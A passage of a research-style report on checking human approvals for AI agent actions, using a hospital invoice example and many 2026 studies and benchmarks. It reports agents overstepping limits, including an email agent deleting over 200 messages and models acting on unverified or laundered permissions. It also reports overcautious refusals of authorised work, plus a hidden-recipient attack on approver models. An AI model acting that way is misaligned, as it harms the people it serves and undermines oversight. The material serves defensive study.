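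The ordinary rule is the better one for a single payment. A delegation lets somebody go on acting, so it makes sense to ask before each act whether the delegation is still in force. Lena's approval was one completed decision, and whether she had the power to make it is a fact about 5 June. The conditions therefore belong to two different times:

| When Lena approves | When the gateway pays |
|---|---|
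| She is competent to approve | The approval matches the payment |
| Her chain of authority is live | The approval is unexpired and unused |
| She has no disqualifying interest | Nobody has withdrawn the approval |
| | The agent's chain of acting is live |

The gateway should still recheck the left-hand column on 9 June, using the latest record of what was true on 5 June. By then the hospital may have learned that someone else used Lena's login, or that her appointment was never valid. Any Northway shares she bought on 7 June could not have influenced her decision on 5 June, unless she was already planning to buy them.

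In Bucci's own scheme, a person's prior intent still holds when they are temporarily unavailable. If they become permanently incapacitated, their original intent continues to govern under a designated authority, an arrangement Bucci compares to existing legal instruments such as a durable power of attorney. The case for rechecking is much stronger for standing approvals. An approval such as "Pay any Northway invoice under £5,000 for the next year" lets an agent keep acting, so it works like a delegation, and Lena's successor should have to confirm it.

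As with deputies, the reason for leaving matters. If the hospital dismissed Lena over suspicious payments, it should put everything she had approved on hold. Her successor should be able to withdraw any of her approvals, and a short expiry date limits how long a forgotten approval stays valid. A hospital that prefers the stricter rule can also require the approver to hold the office at the time of payment, but this creates extra work whenever staff change.

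Under either rule, the successor may cancel the approval just as the gateway sends the money, a race that Bucci calls unavoidable. One event has to count as earlier. The hospital can use its own database to set the order, but Li and colleagues point out that a check at the sender does not determine the order of events at a separate receiver. For that, the hospital and the bank would have to coordinate their systems.

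### What the approver saw

An approval can meet all seven conditions even if Lena didn't understand the payment. Suppose the purchasing agent writes the text beside the button, "Pay Northway's monthly invoice, £48,000", and leaves out the new bank account. Lena clicks, and the software attaches the digest of the real payment to her approval. Her approval then matches the payment exactly, although she never saw the new account, which is the most important detail.

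Kodathala and colleagues use trusted software to write the approval request directly from the tool call. The request lists every recipient, flags new ones and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. In one of their tests, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, but the email also had a hidden second recipient. All 15 language models acting as approvers said yes when they were given only the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they were given the request written from the tool call.

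The full test used 23 harmful requests, 11 harmless ones and models from nine companies. The models refused 30 per cent of the harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98 per cent when shown the trusted display. The display also raised refusals of harmless requests from none to 16 per cent. Most of these occurred because the models took placeholder text in the test messages for a mistake, and without those refusals the figure would have been about 2 per cent. The study involved no human approvers, so it supports using the display for automated reviewers but gives no estimate of how many errors Lena would catch.

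The display also needs enough detail. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated an imperfect human approver, harmful requests succeeded 20 per cent of the time if the display showed only the payee and amount, and 6 per cent of the time with the full display. Northway's two versions have the same payee and amount, so the shorter display would hide the change.

An accurate account of an agent's next action can still leave out how the agent reached it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. The reviewer has to connect the request with that earlier step and the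 user's restriction to see the problem.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers, divided equally among four displays, to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The fourth display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
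|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The ledger records the user's restriction word for word, identifies the exact action, states the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, and links each statement to its evidence. For the auditor's file, it would record that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent proposes to send it to the auditor. The reviewer would decide whether sending it breaks the restriction.

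Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and whether organising it helped further is uncertain. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, whereas a finance director may see hundreds of legitimate invoices for each bad one and pay less attention as a result.

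Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. A signed and perfectly matched approval is good evidence that Lena clicked, but weaker evidence that she considered the new account. Software cannot observe her understanding, so the verifier could not check it as an eighth condition. Software can record the text on her screen and the program that wrote it. The hospital could require trusted software to show her the payee, amount, old account and new account, and could reject any approval she gave based on the agent's description alone.

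### Proving an approval to another system

The payment sub-agent may learn about Lena's approval from the purchasing agent, which could be mistaken or under an attacker's control. Verifying the purchasing agent's identity doesn't show that its claim is true. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, in which each claim comes with records from a log that the sending agent cannot write to. A separate signing service keeps the log, and the receiver can verify the records without contacting that service.

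The claim that a person approved something needs three linked records:

1. an approval by a named person, who is neither an agent nor the party that made the request;
2. the request which that person answered;
3. the system's record of the action that the request concerned.

The links are necessary because an agent chooses the labels for its own actions, so an approval of "invoice-payment-7" does not by itself show what the person agreed to. A further check, "covers", compares the approved action with the one in the message. For example, an approval of a $5 refund does not cover a request for $50. The check passes if the tool and all its inputs are the same, or if the message relies on a broader grant that the approval created.

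Each claim is proven, unproven or failed, and an agent's own report can never prove a claim. If a message reads "Tom has approved, go ahead" and has no records attached, the claim that Tom approved is unproven, and the receiver should treat it as unsupported testimony.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained false claims of 16 kinds. The protocol rejected 626 of the false messages, flagged 76 as unproven and accepted 10. In all 10, the evidence was real but out of date. For example, a sender cited tests that a program had passed before someone changed it, although the changed program failed them. A2A, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, accepted all 712 false messages because it does not check such claims.

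An approval can go out of date in the same way. The three records could prove that Lena approved version 2 on 5 June, but not that the approval still stood on 9 June, so the hospital's gateway would have to check whether anyone had withdrawn or used it. Ghosh also notes that an approval matched only by tool and inputs would cover every later message that shares them, so a one-time approval needs a unique request number or a suitable grant. The scheme depends on trusting the signing service, which could put false records in the log.

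### Mandates for agent payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies many of these ideas to shopping. It records a user's authorisation in signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these particular items, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. The merchant signs the final checkout, and both mandates include a digest of that checkout, so neither can be used for a different purchase.

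The user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software. AP2 forbids using a language model there. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign both mandates for it. If they want the agent to shop alone, they sign open mandates that set limits on the purchase and name the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later signs the final mandates, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the user's limits.

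Open mandates carry more risk because the user has not seen the actual purchase. AP2 recommends making them expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until the agent has received a rejection for the previous attempt. That rule applies to the shopping agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker, so a payment company should also keep its own list of used mandates. Under AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant or credential provider that cannot resolve one of the user's limits can return an error and bring the user back to approve the exact purchase.

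Merchants can use AP2 within a wider shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 mandates* requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's full signed response, so the signature on the mandate covers the merchant's terms too. If a buyer disputes a purchase, the mandates and the signed receipts are evidence of what each party saw.

If the hospital bought from Northway this way, a mandate could show that Lena had approved a payment of £48,000 to a particular account. The hospital would still have to check whether she had the authority to approve it, and whether she had a conflict of interest, before letting her sign.

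The standards are still changing. AP2 is moving to working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework to let merchants, card issuers and networks see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information today, so a bank that receives an agent's card payment may be unable to check it against the customer's instructions.

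## What goes wrong when authority is inferred from text

Each of the seven conditions for a valid approval depends on facts such as appointments, limits and declared interests. A verifier without an authority record has to infer those facts from emails, summaries and an agent's saved notes. It will sometimes infer them wrongly, and reading the same text more carefully will not always correct the mistake.

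### Two situations, one email thread

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an action is authorised depends on relations that an institution holds in its records, such as who is deputy and who has an interest in a supplier.
2. Two situations can share every visible word and differ in those relations.
3. A verifier that sees only the words receives the same input in both situations, so it must treat them alike.
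4. If the action is authorised in one situation but not in the other, the verifier gets one of them wrong.

Suppose that on 3 June, before version 2 of the Northway invoice exists, the payment sub-agent proposes to pay version 1. The email thread contains the invoice for £48,000, Priya's message naming Tom as deputy, and a clerk's reply, "Tom has approved, go ahead". Tom disclosed his Northway shares in March on a form that went to the register of interests, but the thread does not mention them. Compare this with a hospital where Tom owns no shares in Northway and has declared that he has no interest in it.

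| | With Tom's disclosure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Email thread | The same | The same |
| Register of interests | Tom owns shares in Northway | Tom has declared no interest |
| Tom's approval | Invalid | Valid |
| Correct decision | Hold the payment | Pay |

A verifier that reads only the thread can either pay in both cases, relying on a conflicted approval in one, or hold both payments, delaying a valid one. If it instead pays at random with probability p, it is right with probability p when the approval is valid and 1 − p when it is conflicted, which still averages one half.

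The hospital could require every approval email to include a declaration of interests. The two threads would then differ, provided Tom declared his shares correctly. But the verifier would still miss any fact that nobody had copied into the thread, such as Priya's decision an hour earlier to end Tom's role.

A digital signature has a similar limit. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of paired cases to prove that a verifier whose only evidence is a correctly signed statement cannot always tell whether the statement is true. Tom's signature under "I have no interest in Northway" would prove that he made the statement, but the signed text would be identical if the statement were false.

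### When an observation is enough

Li and colleagues, whose "Admit" condition appeared in the previous section, prove a general version of this argument. Let S be the full state of affairs, including the institution's records, and let a be the proposed action. Y(S, a) is 1 if the action is authorised and 0 if it is not. O(S) is what the verifier can observe. The observation is "authority-sufficient" if some decision rule d always gives the right answer:

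d(O(S), a) = Y(S, a) for every S

Their Proposition 1 is that an observation is authority-sufficient exactly when the following holds for every action a and every pair of states S and S′:

If O(S) = O(S′), then Y(S, a) = Y(S′, a).

A verifier can always be right if and only if situations that look the same to it have the same correct answer. A rule gives one answer to situations that look the same, so if the rule is always right, their correct answers must agree. Conversely, if their correct answers always agree, a rule that gives the shared answer is always right.

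Whether an observation is enough depends on which situations can arise. At a hospital that never lets anyone with shares in a supplier become a deputy, the missing disclosure would not matter. The proposition guarantees only that a correct rule exists, and a language model may still fail to follow it.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on models that had to decide which version of a program's settings was official. In one task, the settings controlled what the program removed from its logs. The existing version removed login details but not cookies, and a later version removed both. The later version was official only if an outside publication service had accepted it. The model should adopt it in that case and leave the settings alone if the service had rejected it, but the files looked the same either way.

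Li and colleagues gave four tasks of this kind to two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model did each task with two directions of change and two states of authority, making 32 combinations. They ran every combination with four kinds of evidence, for 128 cases in all.

| Evidence given to the model | Cases resolved correctly, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Version history, with the candidate version unavailable | 0 |
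| Both versions, without the authority facts | 0 |
| Both versions, with the publication service's receipts | 32 |
| Both versions, with the same facts as typed records | 32 |

When the model had both versions, adding the authority facts changed the result from 0 to 32. The result here was the same whether the facts came as raw receipts or typed records. The top row is not a useful baseline because the model had no candidate to adopt.

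The zeros arose because the models declined to decide without the authority facts. They never adopted a version they should have rejected. Li and colleagues counted declining as a failure because it left the task unresolved, even where the settings were already correct. The experiment therefore shows that authority facts let a model finish legitimate work, not that they prevented harmful actions.

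A verifier that sees only text often does best to decline. In the hospital example, that would mean holding both payments until somebody checked the register. Models do not reliably decline. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests that looked identical to them, though only one request in each pair was authorised. The models carried out both requests in 55 per cent of pairs.

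### Correlation, better models and human practice

Most emails that report an approval are probably accurate, so a hospital that relied on them would usually pay correctly. Real threads also differ in ways that help someone judge whether an approval is real. For example, a message from Tom's own account is better evidence than a clerk's report of what he said.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove how far such differences can help. Let p_L be the probability that a text-based check accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the check reads in the two cases. Then:

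p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if both cases produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. The same inequality holds for honest mistakes. Suppose that 90 per cent of correct reports of an approval include the invoice number, 60 per cent of mistaken ones do, and the reports differ in no other way. The distance is then 0.3, so the acceptance rate for correct reports can be at most 30 percentage points higher than the rate for mistaken ones, whatever check is used. A check that requires the invoice number achieves this gap.

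Even if 99 per cent of reported approvals were valid, a hospital that made 2,000 payments a year based on them would make about 20 without valid approval. These would tend to be cases like Tom's, where the thread looks routine because the important fact is not in it. The correlation between reported and valid approvals may be good enough for choosing which invoices to review first, but it is a poor basis for releasing £48,000.

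A more capable model may infer more from the text, such as that the clerk, not Tom, wrote the message, or that a date falls outside Priya's leave. It may also be better at detecting when clarification is needed. But if the two threads are identical, it has no more information than a weaker model.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released that year, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 350 pairs of cases. In one case of each pair, the user had stated a fact, such as where they lived. In the other, the same fact came from a source that the test's rules did not allow the agent to act on, such as a third party's report. A later task required the agent to use the fact, for example to update the user's profile.

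When the agent's memory contained the fact but not its source, the models acted in 49.4 per cent of authorised cases and 50.3 per cent of unauthorised ones. The two rates were close for every model, as expected when the text is identical in both cases. For GPT-5.5 they were 52.0 and 54.3 per cent.

The memory's wording then included the source, so the two cases no longer looked the same. The models still acted in 40.5 per cent of unauthorised cases, compared with 53.6 per cent of authorised ones. Better models could reduce this remaining error because the source was stated in the memory, but they could not have recovered the source when it was missing.

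People also infer authority from context, and organisations could hardly function if they did not. The assistant who chose a $150 courier for an urgent document had no written permission but probably acted within their authority. An agent that never inferred authority would be a nuisance when decisions are small and easy to reverse.

But a clerk at the hospital usually knows more than the thread contains. The clerk may remember Tom mentioning his shares, or can ask Lena. In the terms of Proposition 1, the clerk has a richer observation. A temporary clerk with only the thread would face the same limit as software. The Idaho wheat growers' trust in the county committee was also reasonable given what they had seen, but they still lost their insurance claim.

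Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested three models with a memory that wrongly described an employee, Alice, as an administrator. When the models could also consult a directory showing Alice's actual, lower clearance, they decided every request correctly. Kwon made sure the directory was correct, so the test does not show what the models would do if it were wrong.

### How an unverified claim becomes an apparent fact

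Sometimes the original text contains the necessary information, but a later step removes it. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so agents summarise earlier work and save short notes, known as memory, for later use. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite a February 2026 incident in which software condensed an email agent's context and lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The owner had asked the agent only to review messages, but it deleted more than 200 of them.

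At the hospital, an agent might write, "The clerk reports that Tom approved version 1; not yet checked." If a summary shortened this to "Tom approved version 1," the verifier would no longer know that nobody had checked the claim.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how this kind of loss affects a model acting as a verifier. The test used 40 risky actions, such as approving a supplier's $9,800 invoice with no matching purchase order, and 16 routine, safe ones, such as sending a customer a standard receipt. Approving the invoice would be legitimate with verified authorisation, but if the claim of authorisation is unsupported, the verifier should refuse the action or refer it to someone else.

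Each action appeared in four conditions: with no claim that it was authorised, with a claim marked "unverified", with an unmarked claim, and with a claim marked "verified". The table shows the average rate at which five of the eleven models approved the risky actions.

| Model | No claim | Marked unverified | Claim alone | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
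| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Removing the "unverified" label raised approval from 5 to 60 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. Both models treated an unlabelled claim almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral-7B approved everything, even when the label was present.

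Nine of the eleven models were small, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, so the rates are a poor guide to what a leading model of late 2026 would do. But the largest increase came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much newer than most of the others. Removing the label also removed the words attributing the claim to a planning agent, so the change involved more than one word. Attribution alone was weak protection for some models. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87 per cent of risky actions when the claim was marked only as reported by the requester.

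Hu then examined how often ordinary processing removes a claim's unverified status. Of 60 summaries written by five models, 10 to 13 per cent lost this status, depending on which of two AI annotators judged them. Memory notes lost it much more often. Across 250 notes, the rate ranged from 36 per cent for Mistral-7B to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The task made a large difference even for the same model, as Llama-3.1-8B lost the status in none of its 12 summaries.

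In a full chain of these steps, one model summarised the proposal, another compressed it into memory, and a third, the verifier, decided whether to approve the action. Three different verifiers approved 0 to 5 per cent of the risky actions when they could see the original label, and 57 to 81 per cent after the summary and memory steps.

While the label was visible, the verifiers also rejected between 47 and 100 per cent of the safe actions. After processing removed the label, they rejected none. The label made them more cautious about everything, but they did not separate good requests from bad ones very well with or without it.

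A better summariser preserved wording about the claim's status in 98 per cent of cases, up from 59 per cent, but two verifiers still approved 43 and 48 per cent of the risky actions. The summaries often stated that the action was authorised and put the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

### Why a warning to the verifier is not enough

Hu tested a remedy on six of the models, instructing the verifier to accept only verified authorisation. With this instruction, removing the "unverified" label no longer raised approval for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it raised approval more than before for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B became much more likely to refuse safe actions labelled "verified".

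Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly could not tell whether a note containing only "Tom approved version 1" was originally marked "verified" or "unverified", because either label could have been lost in the same way. Under the strict instruction it should refuse in both cases, which is safe but blocks the payment even when somebody had properly checked it.

Instructing the model that writes the memory is more promising, because that model still has the original text. Zhan and colleagues compared seven models using seven sets of instructions for writing memory, most adapted from existing products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim ended up with more authority than its source allowed. On average, the models left out 74.0 per cent of unauthorised claims, kept 8.2 per cent with their limits intact, and kept 17.8 per cent without them. About two-thirds of the claims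 they kept had lost their limits.

GPT-5.5 looked much safer, with 5.2 per cent of claims gaining authority, but mainly because it left out so many claims. Nearly half of those it kept had lost their limits. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep a particular claim, the average rate of false authority rose to 55.8 per cent. When they also asked them to include the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement, the rate fell to 9.9 per cent. At a hospital, that could still mean that one unauthorised claim in ten appeared to be authorised.

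A claim can also become false after it is made. Kwon gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, conversations about Alice, an administrator who later lost that role. When the conversation included the change, both products stored it, and the agent granted none of the requests that Alice was no longer entitled to make. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept a confident statement of her old role, and the agent granted 69 per cent of requests with one product and 75 per cent with the other.

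This test was small, with four conversations and 16 requests for each product and condition, but it involved no deception. At the hospital, "Tom is Priya's deputy" would be accurate on 3 June and wrong on 15 June. If a memory kept the sentence without its dates, the verifier would have no basis for rejecting it.

### An agent that reads its own log as permission

Cerruti and colleagues studied what happens when an agent keeps updating its memory of who may do what. In their benchmark, EAL-Bench, one model reads an organisation's messages and writes the memory. A second model receives the memory and a request, but not the messages, and decides whether to act. Ordinary software keeps a hidden ledger of the correct permissions. The researchers tested seven writing models and two acting models on purchasing, cybersecurity and financial trading, with no attacker involved.

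In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier called TableWorks, and later narrows this to lunches. A purchasing database then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that writes the stored permission adds that category to it, although no approver has widened it. The model that acts on the permission later orders $6,000 of refreshments.

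These memories had fields for the buyer, supplier, limit and dates, like an authority record. When the writing models built them from the whole history at once, the acting models carried out 0.8 per cent of unauthorised requests. When the writing models updated the memory a few messages at a time, without going back to earlier ones, the figure was 27.7 per cent. A structured format therefore does not make a record reliable if a model fills it in from unreliable sentences.

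The fault lay almost entirely in the memory rather than in the acting models. When the memory contained a false permission, the models acted on it in 386 of 390 trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the models took an unauthorised action in only one of 390.

To find out how false permissions arise, the researchers generated purchasing histories that were identical except for later messages repeating an old permission that the approver had since changed. These messages came from colleagues or automated status updates, never from the approver. With no repetitions, the memory wrongly authorised 0.5 per cent of unauthorised requests. The rate was 17.5 per cent with two repetitions and 13.4 per cent with four. The models that wrote the memory were treating statements about a permission as changes to it.

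Keeping all the original messages would prevent the loss of information, but the acting model would still have to work out the current permissions. When Cerruti and colleagues supplied the whole history instead of a memory, the acting models carried out none of 72 unauthorised requests in purchasing, 43 of 128 in cybersecurity and 25 of 192 in trading. In a separate check with fully correct memories, the same models made no authorisation errors. The history contained enough information for a correct decision, but a plain statement of the current permissions was much easier to use.

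An agent's own activity adds more text. After each request, Cerruti and colleagues appended a log line recording what the agent had done, and had the writing model update its memory. They repeated this for three rounds. A control group received the same number of updates, but with neutral notices instead of log lines.

The writing models created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own log lines, compared with four based only on the notices in the control. In one case, the agent correctly referred an unauthorised $5,700 coffee service order to a person, and the log recorded the referral along with the buyer, supplier, category and amount. The writing model turned this record of the referral into a new, active permission for exactly that order.

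By the third round, the share of authorised requests that the agents carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control group, but the share of unauthorised requests was only 2.7 points higher. The loss of legitimate work was greatest in cybersecurity, while trading was almost unaffected. In the cybersecurity tests, memories held an average of 4.4 genuine permissions, compared with 5.8 in the control group. Cerruti and colleagues did not establish which log lines had caused the genuine permissions to disappear. All the cases were synthetic, so the rates may differ in a real organisation.

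Telling the writing models to record only permissions granted by an authorised approver reduced the number of records based on log lines by 91 per cent, but it did not restore the lost work. In the tests without log lines, the same instruction cut unauthorised actions in purchasing from 26.6 to 8.5 per cent but nearly doubled them in cybersecurity, from 10.5 to 20.4 per cent. The main fault in cybersecurity was that the software rejected updates, mostly because they did not fit within the memory's size limit, which left withdrawn permissions in force. The instruction made rejections more common, mainly because the models wrote badly formed updates more often.

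The hospital can avoid both problems by keeping the agent's log separate from the authority record. The agent would log that it had referred an order to Priya, but only a decision she made through the approval service could add or remove a permission.

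## Telling the model the facts and checking them outside the model

A hospital with a sound authority record can use it in three ways. It can show the relevant facts to the model that runs its purchasing agent. It can put those facts into a fixed format before the model reads them. Or it can have the payment gateway consult the record itself, whatever the model concludes. These remedies are easy to confuse, but they change different things:

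| Remedy | What it changes | Northway example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the facts | What the model knows | The model learns that Tom owns shares in Northway |
| Structuring the facts | How the model reads them | The model reads this as a relation tuple, not a sentence |
| Enforcing the facts | What happens to the model's proposal | The gateway refuses a payment that relies on Tom's approval |

### What four runtimes tell the model

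A runtime is the software that passes messages to a model and runs its tool calls. Siu and colleagues, whose benchmark of paired requests appeared in the previous section, read the code of four related open-source runtimes to see which facts about a sender reach the model.

| Runtime | What it uses or stores about the sender | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Whether the sender is the owner | Message text |
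| NemoClaw | Whether the chat is on an approved list | Message text |
| SecLawAI | Chat number and first name | Chat number, first name and message text |
| IronClaw | A stable user identifier | Message text |

None of the four runtimes gives the model the sender's verified identity or a list of what the sender may do. OpenClaw reserves some tools for its owner, but Siu and colleagues found no runtime that checks a tool call against the sender's permissions or the source of the text that prompted it.

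OpenClaw's security policy describes the product as a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and the design is reasonable for that use. In a hospital, a message from Lena and a sentence inside Northway's invoice would both reach the model as plain text. The audit covers the code as of late April 2026, so later versions may differ.

### One request with two correct answers

SudoBench contains 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair have the same user request, tool, target and document, if there is one. They differ in only one field from the runtime, which makes the request authorised in one scenario and unauthorised in the other.

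In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client's contact list to a senior colleague. In the authorised case, a header from the runtime identifies the memo's author as the firm's head of strategy and marks this as verified. In the other case, the header names someone at the client company whom the runtime could not verify. The agent should send the list only in the authorised case. This assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent tasks. If the firm had a stricter rule, the agent should refuse in both cases.

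The author changes in 45 of the pairs. Another 45 contain a direct request from the user and vary whether that user has the necessary permission. The remaining 45 use a document from a verified colleague and vary the session's permissions, to test whether a model treats a trusted source as sufficient authority.

The main measure is joint pass. A model passes a pair only if it makes the call in the authorised half and doesn't make it in the other, so a model that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. If the two halves look identical and the model acts with probability p each time, its chance of passing is:

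p(1 − p)

This is at most 25 per cent, and close to zero for a model that nearly always acts or nearly always refuses.

### What the facts changed

Siu and colleagues tested ten models on 24 April and 3 May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They varied two kinds of fact: source labels, which name the author of each document or tool result and state whether the runtime verified that author, and capability lists, which set out what the session may do. They also calculated the effect of adding an external block that would stop every unauthorised call.

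| Condition | Joint pass | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority facts | 5.8% | 40.1% | 61.0% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 54.4% | 63.2% |
| Capability lists | 45.9% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| Both | 49.3% | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Both, with a perfect block | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

The 5.8 per cent in the top row is due to chance. Without authority facts, both halves of a pair look the same, so the models got almost as many pairs exactly backwards (4.7 per cent).

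Supplying the facts made the models much better at refusing but hardly changed how much authorised work they completed. Each kind of fact helped most where the answer depended on it. Source labels, for example, raised joint pass from 6.2 to 49.6 per cent on the pairs in which the author changed and had no significant effect on the other pairs. On the pairs in which the author changed, six of the ten models did worse with both kinds of fact than with source labels alone.

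### Why a perfect block reaches only 63 per cent

If the gate blocks every unauthorised action, the unauthorised half of every pair passes automatically. The joint pass rate then equals the share of authorised requests that the model completes, which was 62.9 per cent. In the other 37.1 per cent, the model never made the required call, and a gate cannot make it on the model's behalf.

Siu and colleagues used another model to classify 500 of these failures. In 22 per cent, the model refused an authorised request because the material was sensitive, giving a reason such as "this is HR data". In 12 per cent, it wrongly reported an authorisation as missing. A third had other causes, such as confusion about the task, and the reason for the remaining third was unclear. Adding capability lists to source labels made the models less likely to refuse because material was sensitive but more likely to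 misread their permissions.

Each run ended after five turns, and 15 per cent of the failures with both kinds of fact came from reaching that limit. Excluding those runs, the models completed 66.7 per cent of authorised requests. The 37 per cent failure rate is therefore an upper limit on deliberate refusals.

The models behind this average differed widely. Given both kinds of fact, GPT-5.4 refused nearly every unauthorised request but completed only 33.3 per cent of authorised ones, so the block did not raise its joint pass. Grok 4.20 completed 78.5 per cent of authorised requests but refused only 32 per cent of unauthorised ones. The block raised its joint pass from 17.0 to 78.5 per cent, the highest of the ten. A model that often carries out unauthorised requests can therefore look like the best choice when the block is perfect, but it would do the most damage if the block missed some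 of them.

For two of the three groups of pairs, real software could block the call by looking up a permission. For the third, where the author changes, the software also needs a record of which text caused the call, and most runtimes do not keep one. The 63 per cent is therefore an upper limit for today's systems.

A smaller test in a fictional hospital gave similar results. Across 45 pairs, the joint pass rate with the relevant kind of fact ranged from 39.3 to 64.0 per cent, depending on the group. The models took neither action in 35 to 42 per cent of pairs, whatever facts they had.

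Blocking a bad action can sometimes help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tasks in which a forbidden change would silently corrupt the data and make success impossible, so blocking the change raised the success rate. In the hospital, refusing a payment to the wrong account leaves the money available for the right one, but the agent still has to propose the right payment.

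Once Lena has approved version 2, the hospital can depend less on the agent by having ordinary software release the stored payment without waiting for a request from a model. The hospital can also keep a list of approved payments that have not gone out and alert a clerk when one has been on the list for more than a day.

### The same facts in a different format

Li and colleagues tested the effect of format separately. Raw receipts and typed records worked equally well in the experiment in the previous section, but not in a second experiment with 96 calls.

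Two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, had to decide whether to publish work from a shared workspace. Each model made 16 calls with each of three kinds of evidence, and publication was unauthorised in half of the calls. The raw receipts and the typed records contained the same facts.

| Evidence | Unsafe proposals, DeepSeek | Unsafe proposals, GPT-5.4 Nano | No usable decision, both models |
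|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 32 |
| Raw receipts | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 32 |
| Typed records | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 32 |

Changing from receipts to typed records cut DeepSeek's unsafe proposals from eight to none but raised GPT-5.4 Nano's from one to six. The combined total fell from nine to six, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 Nano got much worse.

DeepSeek's zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the model gave no usable decision in seven of the eight unauthorised cases. It also gave none in four of the eight authorised cases, so the typed format made it less useful as well as less dangerous.

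The exact rates are uncertain because each cell has only eight cases, but there is other evidence that structured formats can reduce accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a language model on detecting passwords and other confidential material in requests to coding agents, giving it the same policy in plain English and in JSON, a structured data format. On 927 test requests, accuracy was 96.8 per cent with the English version and 90.7 per cent with JSON, although the JSON version wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests. The test used one model and concerned rules, not facts about who holds authority.

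A hospital should therefore not assume that its model will reason better about `budget:supplies#deputy@user:tom` than about "Tom is Priya's deputy". It would have to test both with the model it uses, and again whenever it changes models.

### The same outputs through a gate

Li and colleagues tested what enforcement adds by passing the models' 32 outputs from typed records through an external gate. The gate checked each proposal against the authority facts before allowing any action. They did not rerun the models, so any change in the results came from the gate.

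| Situation | What the models had proposed | What the gate did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 unauthorised | 6 proposals to publish | Blocked all 6 |
| 16 authorised | 12 valid proposals to publish | Carried out all 12 |
| | 4 with no valid proposal | Nothing, as there was nothing to carry out |

All six blocked proposals came from GPT-5.4 Nano, the model that had done worse with typed records. The gate used the same facts and made no mistakes. In the four authorised cases without a valid proposal, DeepSeek had given no usable decision. As in SudoBench, enforcement removed the unauthorised actions but could not recover the missing authorised ones.

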